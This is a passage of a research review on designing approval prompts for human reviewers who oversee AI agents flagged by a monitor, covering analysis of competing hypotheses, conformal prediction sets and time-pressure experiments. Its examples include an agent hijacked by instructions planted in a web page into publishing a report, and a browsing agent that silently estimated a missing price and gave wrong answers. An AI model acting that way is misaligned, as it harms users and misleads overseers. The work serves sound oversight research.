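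In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (2012), Friedman and Zeckhauser argue for showing several possibilities, each with its likelihood and consequences. They examined 379 declassified US intelligence estimates from 1964 to 1994. Just over half considered only one possibility, and 30% considered three or more. Only one estimate, about the Soviet Union in 1990, gave numerical likelihoods for more than two outcomes. It fitted four scenarios into a single figure, with two or three short points explaining each.

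They blame part of this on the habit of judging analysts by a "batting average". Suppose an analyst thinks a ruler has a 60% chance of surviving the year. If she predicts only survival, she will be right 60% of the time and score 0.6 on average. If she gives both outcomes with their probabilities, and her score is the probability she gave to the one that happens, she averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52, so she scores higher by leaving out the alternative. Developers who choose a monitor by how often its top answer is right create the same incentive. The Brier score, where lower is better, avoids it because the 60/40 forecast averages 0.24 and the all-or-nothing one averages 0.40.

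Alternatives take time to read, though. At just over four words a second, three explanations of six words each take more than four of a reviewer's five seconds. They might also weaken a correct warning. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) cites research in which uninformative details diluted judgements based on good evidence. A list of far-fetched innocent explanations could similarly lead a reviewer to allow a leak they would otherwise have stopped.

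### Analysis of competing hypotheses

US analysts must assess alternatives, and many learn to do so with analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the method to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* divides ACH into eight steps.

The analyst first lists the possible explanations and the evidence, then draws a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. Each cell records whether the evidence is consistent with the explanation. The analyst removes evidence that fits every explanation equally well, then ranks the explanations from least to most inconsistent evidence. Finally, the analyst checks whether the conclusion depends on a few crucial items, reports the likelihood of every explanation, and names future signs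 that would change the conclusion.

Suppose a monitor flags an agent's attempt to publish a report on a public site. The agent may have improvised because it couldn't reach the internal drive (a workaround). The team may have approved the publication (a release). Or somebody may have planted instructions in a web page that the agent read (a hijack).

| Evidence | Workaround | Release | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
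| The user asked only for an internal upload | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| The account on the public site is brand new | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| The report is a finished document | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Inconsistent items | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A workaround would normally use an existing account, so the new account counts against it. The third piece of evidence fits all three explanations, so the analyst removes it. No evidence counts against the hijack, so it ranks first.

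That ranking could easily be wrong, because the method doesn't account for base rates. Suppose 1,000 earlier flags of this kind included 600 workarounds, 390 releases and 10 hijacks, and the first two facts in the table were both true of 90 of the workarounds, 1 of the releases and 9 of the hijacks. Of the 100 past cases that match this one, 90 were workarounds, and the probability of a hijack is only 9%.

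Friedman and Zeckhauser object instead to the word "competing", because a contest to find the most likely explanation distracts analysts from unlikely ones with serious consequences. A 9% chance of a hijack deserves attention even though a workaround is ten times as likely.

### Tests of the method

Dhami and colleagues tested ACH on 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation. Half of them, chosen at random, were trained in the method for half a day and told to use it. Everyone then judged which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, given 12 pieces of evidence and each tribe's share of the population. The largest tribe made up 45% of the population, but the evidence favoured a smaller one. By Bayes' rule, the man had a 46% chance of belonging to the smaller tribe and a 31% chance of belonging to the largest.

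| | Used ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the base rates | 12% | 52% |
| Considered how well each item separated the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% |

The last figure for untrained analysts covers only the 16 whose working allowed the comparison. ACH made analysts more careful in some ways, but the experiment detected no improvement in their accuracy. They were also much less likely to use the base rates, which they needed to find the right answer.

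Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed the method's central rule of counting just the inconsistent evidence. Most counted evidence on both sides, as the untrained analysts did. The experiment therefore arguably tested ACH as analysts use it rather than as Heuer designed it, and Dhami and colleagues agree that somebody should test the full method. But following the rule more strictly might not have helped, because counting both sides uses more of the information.

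Other tests give the method little more support. Dhami and colleagues describe a study by Lehner and colleagues of 24 people, in which ACH reduced confirmation bias only among participants who had never worked as analysts. The experienced participants showed less bias to begin with.

Whitesmith (2019) tested the version of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) taught to British analysts. Her participants were 7 UK intelligence staff and 39 staff and students at King's College London, according to a reader's notes on the annotation site Hypothesis (2024). ACH had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on how much the order of the evidence influenced people. With only 46 participants, the test could have missed a modest benefit.

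*Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* has the largest of these samples. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues taught 191 law students either ACH or general facts about bias, then gave them a criminal case with a main suspect. Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect, and their views of the suspect's guilt did not differ. These students showed little confirmation bias for ACH to correct, so the result is weaker evidence about people who start out biased.

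Heuer calls the method "surprisingly effective", and a comparison by Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, found that it had a significant advantage over less formal approaches, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (2006). Heuer also values the written record, which lets others see what an analyst considered. That could be useful after an incident even if the method doesn't improve the original judgement. But 9 of the 25 trained analysts in Dhami and colleagues' experiment reached conclusions that didn't match their tables, so the record may not show how an analyst decided.

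A reviewer with five seconds can't fill in a table. Software could fill it in beforehand, but software with a record of past cases can instead use Bayes' rule and show the likelihoods directly.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction, a machine-learning method, is another way to produce alternatives. It gives a set of possible answers instead of the single answer a conventional classifier gives, and the set should be larger when the classifier is less certain. The developer chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, a rate called coverage.

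*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual procedure. Suppose a developer wants 90% coverage and has 99 past flags, none used to train the model, for which investigators established the true explanation.

1. For each past flag, subtract the probability that the model gave to the true explanation from 1. A high score means the model found the truth surprising.
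2. Sort the scores and find the cut-off. With n past cases and an allowed miss rate of α, it is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the developer takes the 90th-lowest score. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new flag, calculate the same score for every possible explanation, and include those that score 0.85 or less. In other words, include every explanation to which the model gives at least a 15% probability.

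If the model assigns a probability of 70% to a workaround, 22% to a release and 8% to a hijack, the reviewer sees "workaround or release". If it assigns 95% to a workaround, the reviewer sees only "workaround".

The procedure works because the true explanation's score for the new flag is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, old and new, so it has at least a 90% chance of being within the cut-off. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce longer sets. It requires the new flag to be exchangeable with the old ones, which means roughly that it comes from the same mix of cases. A new agent or a new kind of attack can break that assumption.

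The 90% guarantee is an average over many flags and many possible samples of past cases. With only 99 past flags, the coverage a developer gets will typically differ from 90% by about three percentage points. The guarantee also doesn't mean that a particular set has a 90% chance of containing the truth. Hullman and colleagues note that some published research makes this mistake.

The difference can be dangerous when one explanation is rare. If 10 of 1,000 flags are hijacks, the sets could miss all 10 and 90 other true explanations, and still achieve 90% coverage. In the example above, the set left out a hijack even though the model gave it an 8% probability. A reviewer who stops anything with more than a 2% chance of serious harm would want to know about that possibility.

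The set also doesn't show how credible each member is. Hullman and colleagues point to work showing that sets suit people who want to guard against the worst case. A reviewer could do this by stopping an action whenever any explanation in the set is harmful. But this can stop too many actions when the possible harm is minor, and it fails if the set omits the harmful explanation. Calibrated probabilities instead let the reviewer weigh the risk of harm against the drawbacks of stopping the action.

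### What people do with the sets

Longer sets of answers help people who can recognise the right one and hurt people who can't. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) illustrates this with two imaginary readers. An expert always picks the right answer if it is in the set, while a guesser picks from the set at random. Real people are somewhere in between. Suppose a model's top answer is right 80% of the time, and a set of four answers contains the right one 95% of the time. Showing the set instead of the top answer raises the expert's accuracy from 80% to 95% but lowers the guesser's to about 24%.

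Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial with 600 people. Participants named objects in awkward photographs, emotions in Reddit comments, or the type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. They worked with either no help, a list of the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal set. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, but the conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers depending on the task.

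People were more accurate with conformal sets than with the fixed lists in all three tasks. The sets did not consistently make them faster than people without help, and accuracy was lower on groups of cases that the model handled badly. The trial also did not test showing only the model's single best answer, which is the most obvious alternative for an approval prompt.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues had 600 participants each label 16 images with no help, one answer with its probability, ten answers with probabilities, or a conformal set. On ordinary images, the sets were no better than the other displays and sometimes worse. The sets were more useful on images distorted with blur, frost or snow, where the model's top answers were less reliable. This advantage was clearest when the sets were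 small.

With 1,000 possible labels, some sets were very long. Of the 25,000 ordinary images available for the experiment, 1,179 produced sets of more than 60 labels. A set that long accurately reflects the model's uncertainty, but nobody can use it as a list of alternatives in a few seconds, so "unable to identify" would be more useful.

Another approach is to make people choose from the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports a human study in which people performed better when the system restricted them to the set than when they could choose any answer. However, if the set leaves out the right answer, someone who would have found it alone can no longer choose it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) presents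 a way to limit how often this happens and reports a trade-off between accuracy and this kind of harm.

For approval prompts, this kind of restriction would be a bad idea if it ever removed the option to stop, because the reviewer may have information that the monitor lacks, such as the fact that the team never approved a release.

### One recommendation or several

A ranked list is simpler to produce than a conformal set, but it can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In an online experiment, Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues asked people to describe images with help from an image-recognition model. Some saw one recommendation and others saw several, with or without a bar showing the model's confidence. AI recommendations improved accuracy. Showing several ranked recommendations also increased people's confidence and made the task seem easier, whether or not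 the bar appeared.

An approval prompt that makes a decision feel easier could encourage overreliance. Showing probabilities may help prevent this. *Combining Uncertainty Information With AI Recommendations Supports Calibration With Domain Knowledge* (Subramanian et al., 2023) describes a later experiment with images of plants and animals, in which some participants saw the probability of each label. This increased their accuracy but not their confidence. People who knew more about the subject became less confident when they saw the probabilities, which the researchers considered appropriate.

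### Evidence without a verdict

Computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed that AI systems give evidence for and against each option and leave the decision to the person. This should reduce anchoring because the system makes no recommendation.

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) reports three experiments on nutritional decisions. People who saw a simulated AI recommendation with an explanation made better decisions than people without help but learned nothing about nutrition, even when they made their own choice before seeing the recommendation. People who saw only the explanation and had to reach their own conclusion also made better decisions, and they learned about nutrition. The researchers suspect that people had to think harder about an explanation that came without an answer.

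This is encouraging for Miller's proposal, but the explanations did not set out the case for and against every option. Villavicencio and colleagues' diagram included arguments on both sides and didn't improve accuracy. But it accompanied an AI answer, so it wasn't a fair test of evidence alone either.

Withholding the verdict seems poorly suited to a five-second decision, because if the benefit comes from thinking harder, reviewers need time to think. It makes more sense on a second screen, for reviewers who have decided to check.

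### How many alternatives to show

These experiments don't show how many alternatives a person can use in five seconds. Cresswell and colleagues let participants take as long as they liked, and still used sets that averaged fewer than three answers. Reading speed alone makes it unrealistic to show more than one or two alternatives to a reviewer who has only seconds.

Showing one alternative is enough when all the others call for the same action. In the example of the flagged report, a workaround and a hijack are both reasons to stop, so the reviewer only has to compare "unapproved publication" with "approved release". Whether it was a workaround or a hijack matters after the stop, because a hijacked agent may need to be shut down. The software can show those two possibilities on the next screen.

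Grouping the harmful explanations also helps keep reviewers from underestimating the total risk. Suppose the threshold for stopping an action is a 2% risk of harm, and a prompt lists a 1.5% chance of an accidental leak and a 1.5% chance of a hijack. A reviewer who considers each explanation separately will allow the action, even though the total risk is 3%.

Research on judgement also supports naming the opposite possibility. Dhami and colleagues cite Williams and Mandel, who found that people's probability judgements were more accurate and coherent when the question named both an event and its opposite. In an earlier study by Lord, Lepper and Preston, people were less inclined to dismiss conflicting evidence after imagining how they would have responded if it had pointed the other way. A prompt could easily apply the first finding by asking, "Is this upload safe, or could it leak data?"

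The best alternative to show is the most likely one that would change the decision, which may not be the second most likely overall. Suppose an upload has a 90% chance of being a routine release, a 7% chance of being a harmless duplicate and a 3% chance of being a serious leak. If a 2% chance of a leak is enough to change the decision, the reviewer needs to know about the leak and can ignore the duplicate. The message could be "Probably a routine release. 3 in 100 like this leaked data.", which takes less than three seconds to read.

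## Experiments under time pressure

Most of the experiments on displays and alternatives let people take as long as they liked. A reviewer with five seconds is under time pressure, meaning that they have less time than a full check would take. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reviews research showing that hurried people narrow their attention, hold less in working memory, and use less of the available information.

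People with little time also stay closer to an anchor, because moving away from it takes effort and they stop sooner. If the anchor is an AI's recommendation, staying close to it helps when the AI is right but leads to errors when it is wrong.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured how a few extra seconds affect people's ability to catch an AI's mistakes. The researchers trained 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class, then gave them 36 cases with an AI's prediction and 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. In eight cases, the researchers had secretly reversed a correct prediction, choosing cases where a trained person could notice the mistake. Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time, however long they had.

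The effect is statistically significant but imprecise. An extra 15 seconds could have added anything from about 2 to 27 percentage points. Participants also could not move on until time ran out, which may have encouraged them to keep thinking. A reviewer who can click "approve" at any moment might not use the extra seconds.

### Advice before or after a first answer

Swaroop and colleagues tested whether it helps to make people answer before they see the AI's advice. Participants played doctors treating aliens, and could work out the best medicine for each alien from a list of symptoms and a set of rules. The best medicine scored 1, a workable but inferior one scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. The AI gave a short reason with each recommendation. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.70.

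One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's advice together with the puzzle, a third saw it only after giving an answer, which they could then change, and a fourth got a random mix of these arrangements. Each alien had a 60-second countdown that turned orange and then red. People could continue after it reached zero, but a second timer showed how much of the session was left.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked in five-minute blocks that alternated between time pressure and no time pressure. Overreliance here means the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that people followed.

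| First experiment | Score, no clock | Seconds | Overreliance | Score, clock | Seconds | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.58 | 63 | – | 0.59 | 41 | – |
| Advice first | 0.74 | 48 | 51% | 0.72 | 39 | 56% |
| Own answer first | 0.75 | 65 | 37% | 0.75 | 56 | 42% |
| Random mix | 0.70 | 61 | 59% | 0.65 | 44 | 65% |

The rise in overreliance from 51% to 56% when advice came first could be due to chance. The result was weak partly because people who had worked against the clock kept hurrying after it was removed, which made the blocks without a clock a poor comparison. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people each worked one 20-minute session, either with the clock throughout or without it.

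| Second experiment | Score, no clock | Seconds | Overreliance | Score, clock | Seconds | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |
| Random mix | 0.73 | 76 | 50% | 0.73 | 54 | 44% |

Time pressure clearly increased overreliance this time among people who saw the AI's advice first, from 41% to 59%. Without time pressure, the three groups with AI did not differ significantly on any measure. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were faster than those who answered before seeing it, but they followed more bad advice.

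Their scores were still about the same. Half of the AI's imperfect recommendations earned half marks, so following them did limited damage, and hurried people probably followed more of the good advice too. In 20 minutes at these speeds, somebody who saw advice first would treat about 29 aliens and score about 22 points, compared with about 22 aliens and 17 points for somebody who answered first. The researchers reasonably conclude that showing advice first is better under time pressure, but that depends on a mistake being no worse than a missed point. A reviewer for whom one leak is as bad as 50 needless stops would care much more about the overreliance column.

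Overreliance was also a stable habit. The researchers split participants into a more reliant and a less reliant half, and people's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted their half in the last ten, with or without the clock. Personality questionnaires hardly predicted it. In the first experiment, behaviour in the opening block predicted later behaviour only if that block had a clock. These groups were small, at 59 and 41 people, but the result suggests that developers should not assume a reviewer who is careful when relaxed will be careful when hurried.

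Different people may need different prompts. Among overreliant people under time pressure, answering before seeing the advice raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%. The others were about as accurate either way, and faster when they saw the advice first. This was an exploratory analysis of the random-mix group alone, so the result needs to be replicated before developers build on it.

The experiment also differed from most approvals because everything needed for the right answer was on the screen, and even people in a hurry took about 40 seconds.

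### Pathologists with ten seconds

A second study tested professionals on a familiar task under a much shorter time limit. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images with an AI's estimate at least two weeks later. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after three-quarters of that time, but participants could still answer after the countdown ended.

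The AI was a real model, accurate on about half the images and well off on many of the others. The researchers measured reliance with a variant of the usual formula for the weight people give to advice:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

A score of 0 means ignoring the AI, and 1 means adopting its figure.

Average reliance was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. The difference is small but statistically significant (p < 0.01), because each expert was tested both ways.

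Deferring to the AI may not explain the whole increase. The index ignores direction, so a pathologist who starts at 40% and drops to 30%, away from the AI's 60%, still scores 0.25. A careless first estimate also inflates the index, because correcting that estimate later looks like following the AI. Hurried first estimates were worse, missing the true percentage by an average of 15.3 points, compared with 13.6 for unhurried ones.

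In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data with a statistical model that keeps the direction. The AI's figure had a weight of 0.41 in the final answer without time pressure and 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. These weights come from separate models with no test of the difference between them, and noisy first estimates could also affect them. Still, both methods suggest a modest shift towards the AI.

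The shift did not obviously make the experts less accurate. With the AI's help, their average error was 11.7 points without time pressure and 12.2 points under it, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall, they were more accurate with the AI than without it.

The AI brought experts' estimates closer to the truth on average, but it did not improve the decision that depends on them. A common kind of DNA test needs a tissue sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted how often the AI moved an expert's estimate across that threshold. This happened in 67 of 560 judgements. The AI corrected a mistake in 29 of them and turned a right answer into a wrong one in the other 38.

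Experts abandoned a right answer equally often with and without time pressure, in 19 of 280 judgements (7%) in each condition. Their average error in those cases was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4, and the researchers conclude that time pressure makes the mistakes more severe. But each condition had only 19 such cases, and the errors varied widely in both, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

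*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), another paper on the experiment, examines wrong AI advice that resembled the expert's own wrong estimate. Experts gave such advice more weight than advice that conflicted with their view. Time pressure seemed to weaken this preference, perhaps because hurried experts relied on the AI whether or not it agreed with them.

The experts' confidence hardly changed under time pressure, averaging 3.65 on a five-point scale without it and 3.63 with it, even though they relied more on a flawed model when hurried. A hurried reviewer may feel as sure as usual, so asking reviewers whether they are confident would be a poor way to find out who needs more time.

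### When the clock makes people ignore advice

Time pressure can increase or decrease people's reliance on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which time limits increased it and another in which they reduced it.

*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separated the time people had to look at a problem before giving their own answer from the time they had to consider the AI's suggestion before giving a final answer. Most experiments combine these two periods. The tasks were spatial reasoning and estimating how many objects were in a picture.

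Shortening the first period had different effects in different tasks. Shortening the second usually made people less likely to follow the AI. They tended to stick to their first response and needed time to be persuaded to change it.

Much of the disagreement between studies may come from what people see or decide first. In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, time pressure made people rely more on the AI's answer when they saw it first. In Cao and colleagues' tasks, people had already answered, so their own answer was the anchor, and a short time limit made them more likely to keep it. The pathologists had given their first estimates weeks before, so the AI's figure was the most recent number they had seen. This explanation is incomplete, since overreliance also rose slightly among puzzle-solvers who answered first, but their clock ran both before and after they saw the AI's answer.

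The timing of a warning could matter as much as its wording. If the monitor's flag appears two seconds after an approval prompt shows the agent's action, a hurried reviewer may already have decided to approve. The reviewer would then have almost no time left to reconsider.

### Explanations and bonuses

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, varied the time limit and what the screen showed. Their 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task at which people barely beat chance. For each of 24 reviews, they gave their own verdict, saw the AI's, and answered again. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews.

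One group saw only the AI's verdict. Another also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced that verdict, and a third saw an explanation written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT could write an explanation for either verdict on the same review, so the explanations were persuasive rather than informative. Everyone worked under three payment schemes. One paid 50 cents for a right answer, another also deducted 80 cents for a wrong answer, and the third paid the 50 cents only for right answers given within 30 seconds.

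The time limit slightly reduced accuracy. It also made people rush more than necessary. They took about 30 seconds when there was no limit, but only about 20 when they had 30. One participant said of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

The generated explanations produced the highest accuracy overall, but time pressure did the most harm to the people who saw them. When hurried, they corrected fewer of their own mistakes when the AI was right and gave up more of their right answers when it was wrong. More trust in the AI alone would have increased the corrections, so they had become worse at choosing which advice to take, possibly because a written explanation takes time to read and judge.

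When people risked losing money, by contrast, they spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Extra effort helps little when people have no way to tell a fake review from a real one. Reviewers who know what they asked an agent to do are better placed to judge its actions, so the result may understate how much extra care helps with approval prompts.

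### Giving doubtful cases more time

Rastogi and colleagues found that when reviewers have limited time in total, spending most of it on cases where the AI is unsure is optimal if extra time raises accuracy on those cases but not on cases where the AI is confident. When the AI is confident, extra time might only lead reviewers to reject good advice.

They then tested the policy on 479 people with the same student-prediction task. The AI lacked three useful facts about each student that participants could see, so people had something to contribute. The AI's confidence was high in 20 of the 40 cases and low in the other 20. Participants had 25 seconds for each low-confidence case and 10 for each high-confidence one, an average of 17.5. One group also saw a label that showed whether the AI's confidence was low or high.

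| Group | Correct, all cases | Correct when the AI was doubtful and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds per case | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, 17.5 seconds per case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time for doubtful cases | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| AI, more time for doubtful cases, with label | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Reallocating the time alone barely helped. With the label, people overruled more of the AI's low-confidence mistakes, but overall accuracy was no higher than when people worked alone. Only about ten of the 40 cases were such mistakes, so a gain of seven percentage points on them could raise overall accuracy by less than two points.

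The experiment can't show whether the label would help without the extra time, because no group saw it with equal time for every case. If the label alone produced the benefit, a developer could get that benefit without slowing anyone down.

People who got more time on doubtful cases without being told why also became slightly more sceptical of the AI's confident predictions. They agreed with 84% of them, compared with 88% in the other groups without a label. The researchers suspect that people noticed they had longer to study the AI's weakest predictions and so underestimated the AI. A system that gives reviewers more time on some cases should probably tell them why.

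In the first row, people working alone with the same 25 seconds got 61.8% of cases right, far more than people who saw the AI's mistaken answer, even with a label warning that it was unsure. A warning label undoes only part of the harm of showing a wrong answer. Hiding doubtful answers would not necessarily be better overall, because about half of them were correct and seeing those helped.

### Confidence displays against the clock

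McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 flight-simulator experiment is the classic test of a confidence display under pressure. Thirty instructor pilots flew approaches in which ice could build up on the wings or the tail. Wing and tail icing call for different responses, and a decision aid identified which one was occurring, though not always correctly. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw its continually updated confidence in the current case.

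Pilots with the updated display had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This is good evidence that showing trained people a system's confidence in the current case can help them more in an emergency than showing them a single figure for its overall reliability.

A pilot can feel how the aircraft responds and try something else, but a reviewer who approves an irreversible upload can't take it back and try again. The experiment also put every pilot under the same time pressure, so it can't show whether the display would have helped more or less if they'd had more time.

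To find out which format suits a hurried reviewer, researchers would have to vary both the display and the time allowed, but very few experiments do. This table lists those that come closest, along with two that varied only the display.

| Experiment | Display | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Haduong and Smith | No explanation, highlighted words or generated text | No limit or 30 seconds |
| Rastogi and colleagues | Confidence label or none | 10 or 25 seconds, matched to the AI's confidence |
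| *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) | High or low confidence in the adviser | 7 or 10 seconds |
| McGuirl and Sarter | Overall reliability or updated confidence | Same for everyone |
| Du and colleagues | Hit rate, predictive values or overall accuracy | Same for everyone |

*What is Human in Judgment?* compares how people from the US Military Academy and the general public identify aircraft in partly or fully obscured images. Participants classify each aircraft themselves before receiving advice from what they are told is an AI or a human analyst. The adviser's "confidence" describes how much testing and training it has had, which is closer to a general reputation than to the likelihood that a particular answer is right. Both time limits in the study are short, so there is no unhurried group for comparison.

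None of these experiments compares words, numbers, ranges, colours and counts both with and without a time limit, and the shortest limit in the table is seven seconds. They therefore don't show whether the best format in an untimed study would still be best at five seconds.

### What the remedies cost in seconds

Asking people for their own answer first is the better-tested way to reduce overreliance. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, it reduced overreliance under time pressure from 59% to 44%, but it also added 14 seconds per puzzle, which is too long for a five-second decision.

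Whether it pays when there is more time depends on how often the advice is wrong. The AI's recommendation was imperfect in 40 of every 100 puzzles, so a 15-point reduction prevented about six bad acceptances at a cost of 1,400 seconds, or roughly four minutes each. Suppose the reduction and the extra time stay the same elsewhere:

| How often the advice is wrong | Extra time for each bad acceptance prevented |
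|---|---|
| 40 in 100 | 4 minutes |
| 8 in 100 | 19 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26 hours |

Spending 19 minutes to prevent a harm is worthwhile if the harm would take two and a half hours to repair, but not if it would take 15 minutes. Spending 26 hours is too much in either case. Asking reviewers for their own answer first therefore makes sense only for a small group of cases that are already under suspicion.

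Deciding before seeing the AI's advice may also add less time for experts. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared showing an AI's findings alongside an X-ray with showing them only after an initial diagnosis. According to Swaroop and colleagues, both took about the same time. They also cite the study for the concern that experts who have already made a diagnosis may pay less attention to good advice.

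Even over longer periods, working alone first can be a poor use of scarce time. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents and write an essay defending a decision. With 10 minutes, people who had a chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone. Average scores were 3.80 with early access and 2.75 with no chatbot. With 30 minutes, the pattern tended to reverse. People who had the chatbot throughout also remembered less of the documents than those without one. According to an article by Fu for the University of Chicago, people who had it from the start added few arguments of their own even with more time.

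With an answer-first approval prompt, the reviewer would see the agent's action, choose to allow or stop it, and only then see the monitor's verdict. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that, under a short time limit, many reviewers would keep their first answer and ignore a correct warning. When reviewers have only a few seconds, the prompt should show the warning from the start.

Sending doubtful cases to a slower review is more promising, because it need not increase the total time. Spending five seconds on each of the 109 flags from the monitor that is right 8% of the time takes about nine minutes. In that time, the reviewer could instead give 15 flags a full 36-second check. If the monitor again marks 16 flags red and 93 amber, that is enough to check all but one of the red ones.

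If a missed harm counts as 5 and a needless stop as 1, checking all 16 red flags and allowing the amber ones, 2 of which are harmful, gives a total penalty of about 13, including the reviewer's time. Stopping the red flags without checking them gives 19. If a missed harm counts as 50, the reviewer has to stop the amber flags too, and the penalty rises to about 94, compared with 22 for checking everything. Routing makes good use of nine minutes, but when the harms are severe it can't replace a full review, which would take an hour.

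A separate queue for uncertain cases could give a reviewer time to open the file or ask a colleague. Rastogi and colleagues tested a much milder version, in which the same person got 15 more seconds. The AI's confident mistakes would still bypass the queue, and about six of the 20 confident predictions in their experiment were wrong. If a monitor confidently judged a harmful action to be safe, the action would go down the fast route, where it gets the least scrutiny.

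The slower route also works only when the action can wait. In emergency medicine, it often can't. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which examines AI support for trauma teams, identifies a trade-off between accuracy and time as a barrier to giving recommendations. Most uploads and file deletions, however, can wait a few minutes, and the agent can usually work on another part of the task while somebody reviews them.

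## People approving the actions of AI agents

Reviewers who have a few minutes instead of a few seconds still depend on what the screen shows them. Hossain and colleagues' untimed experiment, in which volunteers made 960 decisions, also tested how to arrange the facts. Of its four screens, the bare prompt gave a short description of the action, another added only the action's exact details, and the two fullest contained the same facts in different arrangements.

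One of the two, the log, listed the agent's steps in chronological order. The other, the ledger, put the user's restriction at the top and summarized in one sentence the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending action. It linked to the evidence for that sentence but left reviewers to judge whether the action broke the restriction.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Brier score of reviewers' confidence |
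|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s | 0.210 |
| Exact details | 43% | 90% | 23 s | 0.187 |
| Log | 33% | 88% | 39 s | 0.164 |
| Ledger | 24% | 86% | 33 s | 0.143 |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts, which added 22 seconds to a typical decision. Organising those facts around the consequence seems to have reduced harmful approvals further and saved about five seconds, but with 20 people per screen the reduction is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is 8 points fewer harmful approvals than with the log, with a plausible range from 20 points fewer to 4 points more. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests that depended on a chain of steps, whether they used the ledger or the log.

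Reviewers with more information also stopped slightly more legitimate requests. That hardly matters when half of all requests are harmful, as they were in this study. But if only 10 requests in 10,000 were harmful, replacing the short description with the ledger would, at these rates, stop about three more harmful requests and nearly 600 more legitimate ones.

Brier scores improved with the ledger mostly because reviewers made more correct decisions, not because they could better tell when they were right. Reviewers with the short description were right 68% of the time, and would have scored 0.217 by always claiming 68% confidence. Reviewers with the ledger were right 81% of the time, and would have scored 0.155 by always claiming 81%. Their actual scores were only slightly better than these, so their stated confidence added little information beyond their average accuracy.

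### Clearer screens and misplaced confidence

A clearer screen can also make people more confident when they are wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one study, participants asked the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

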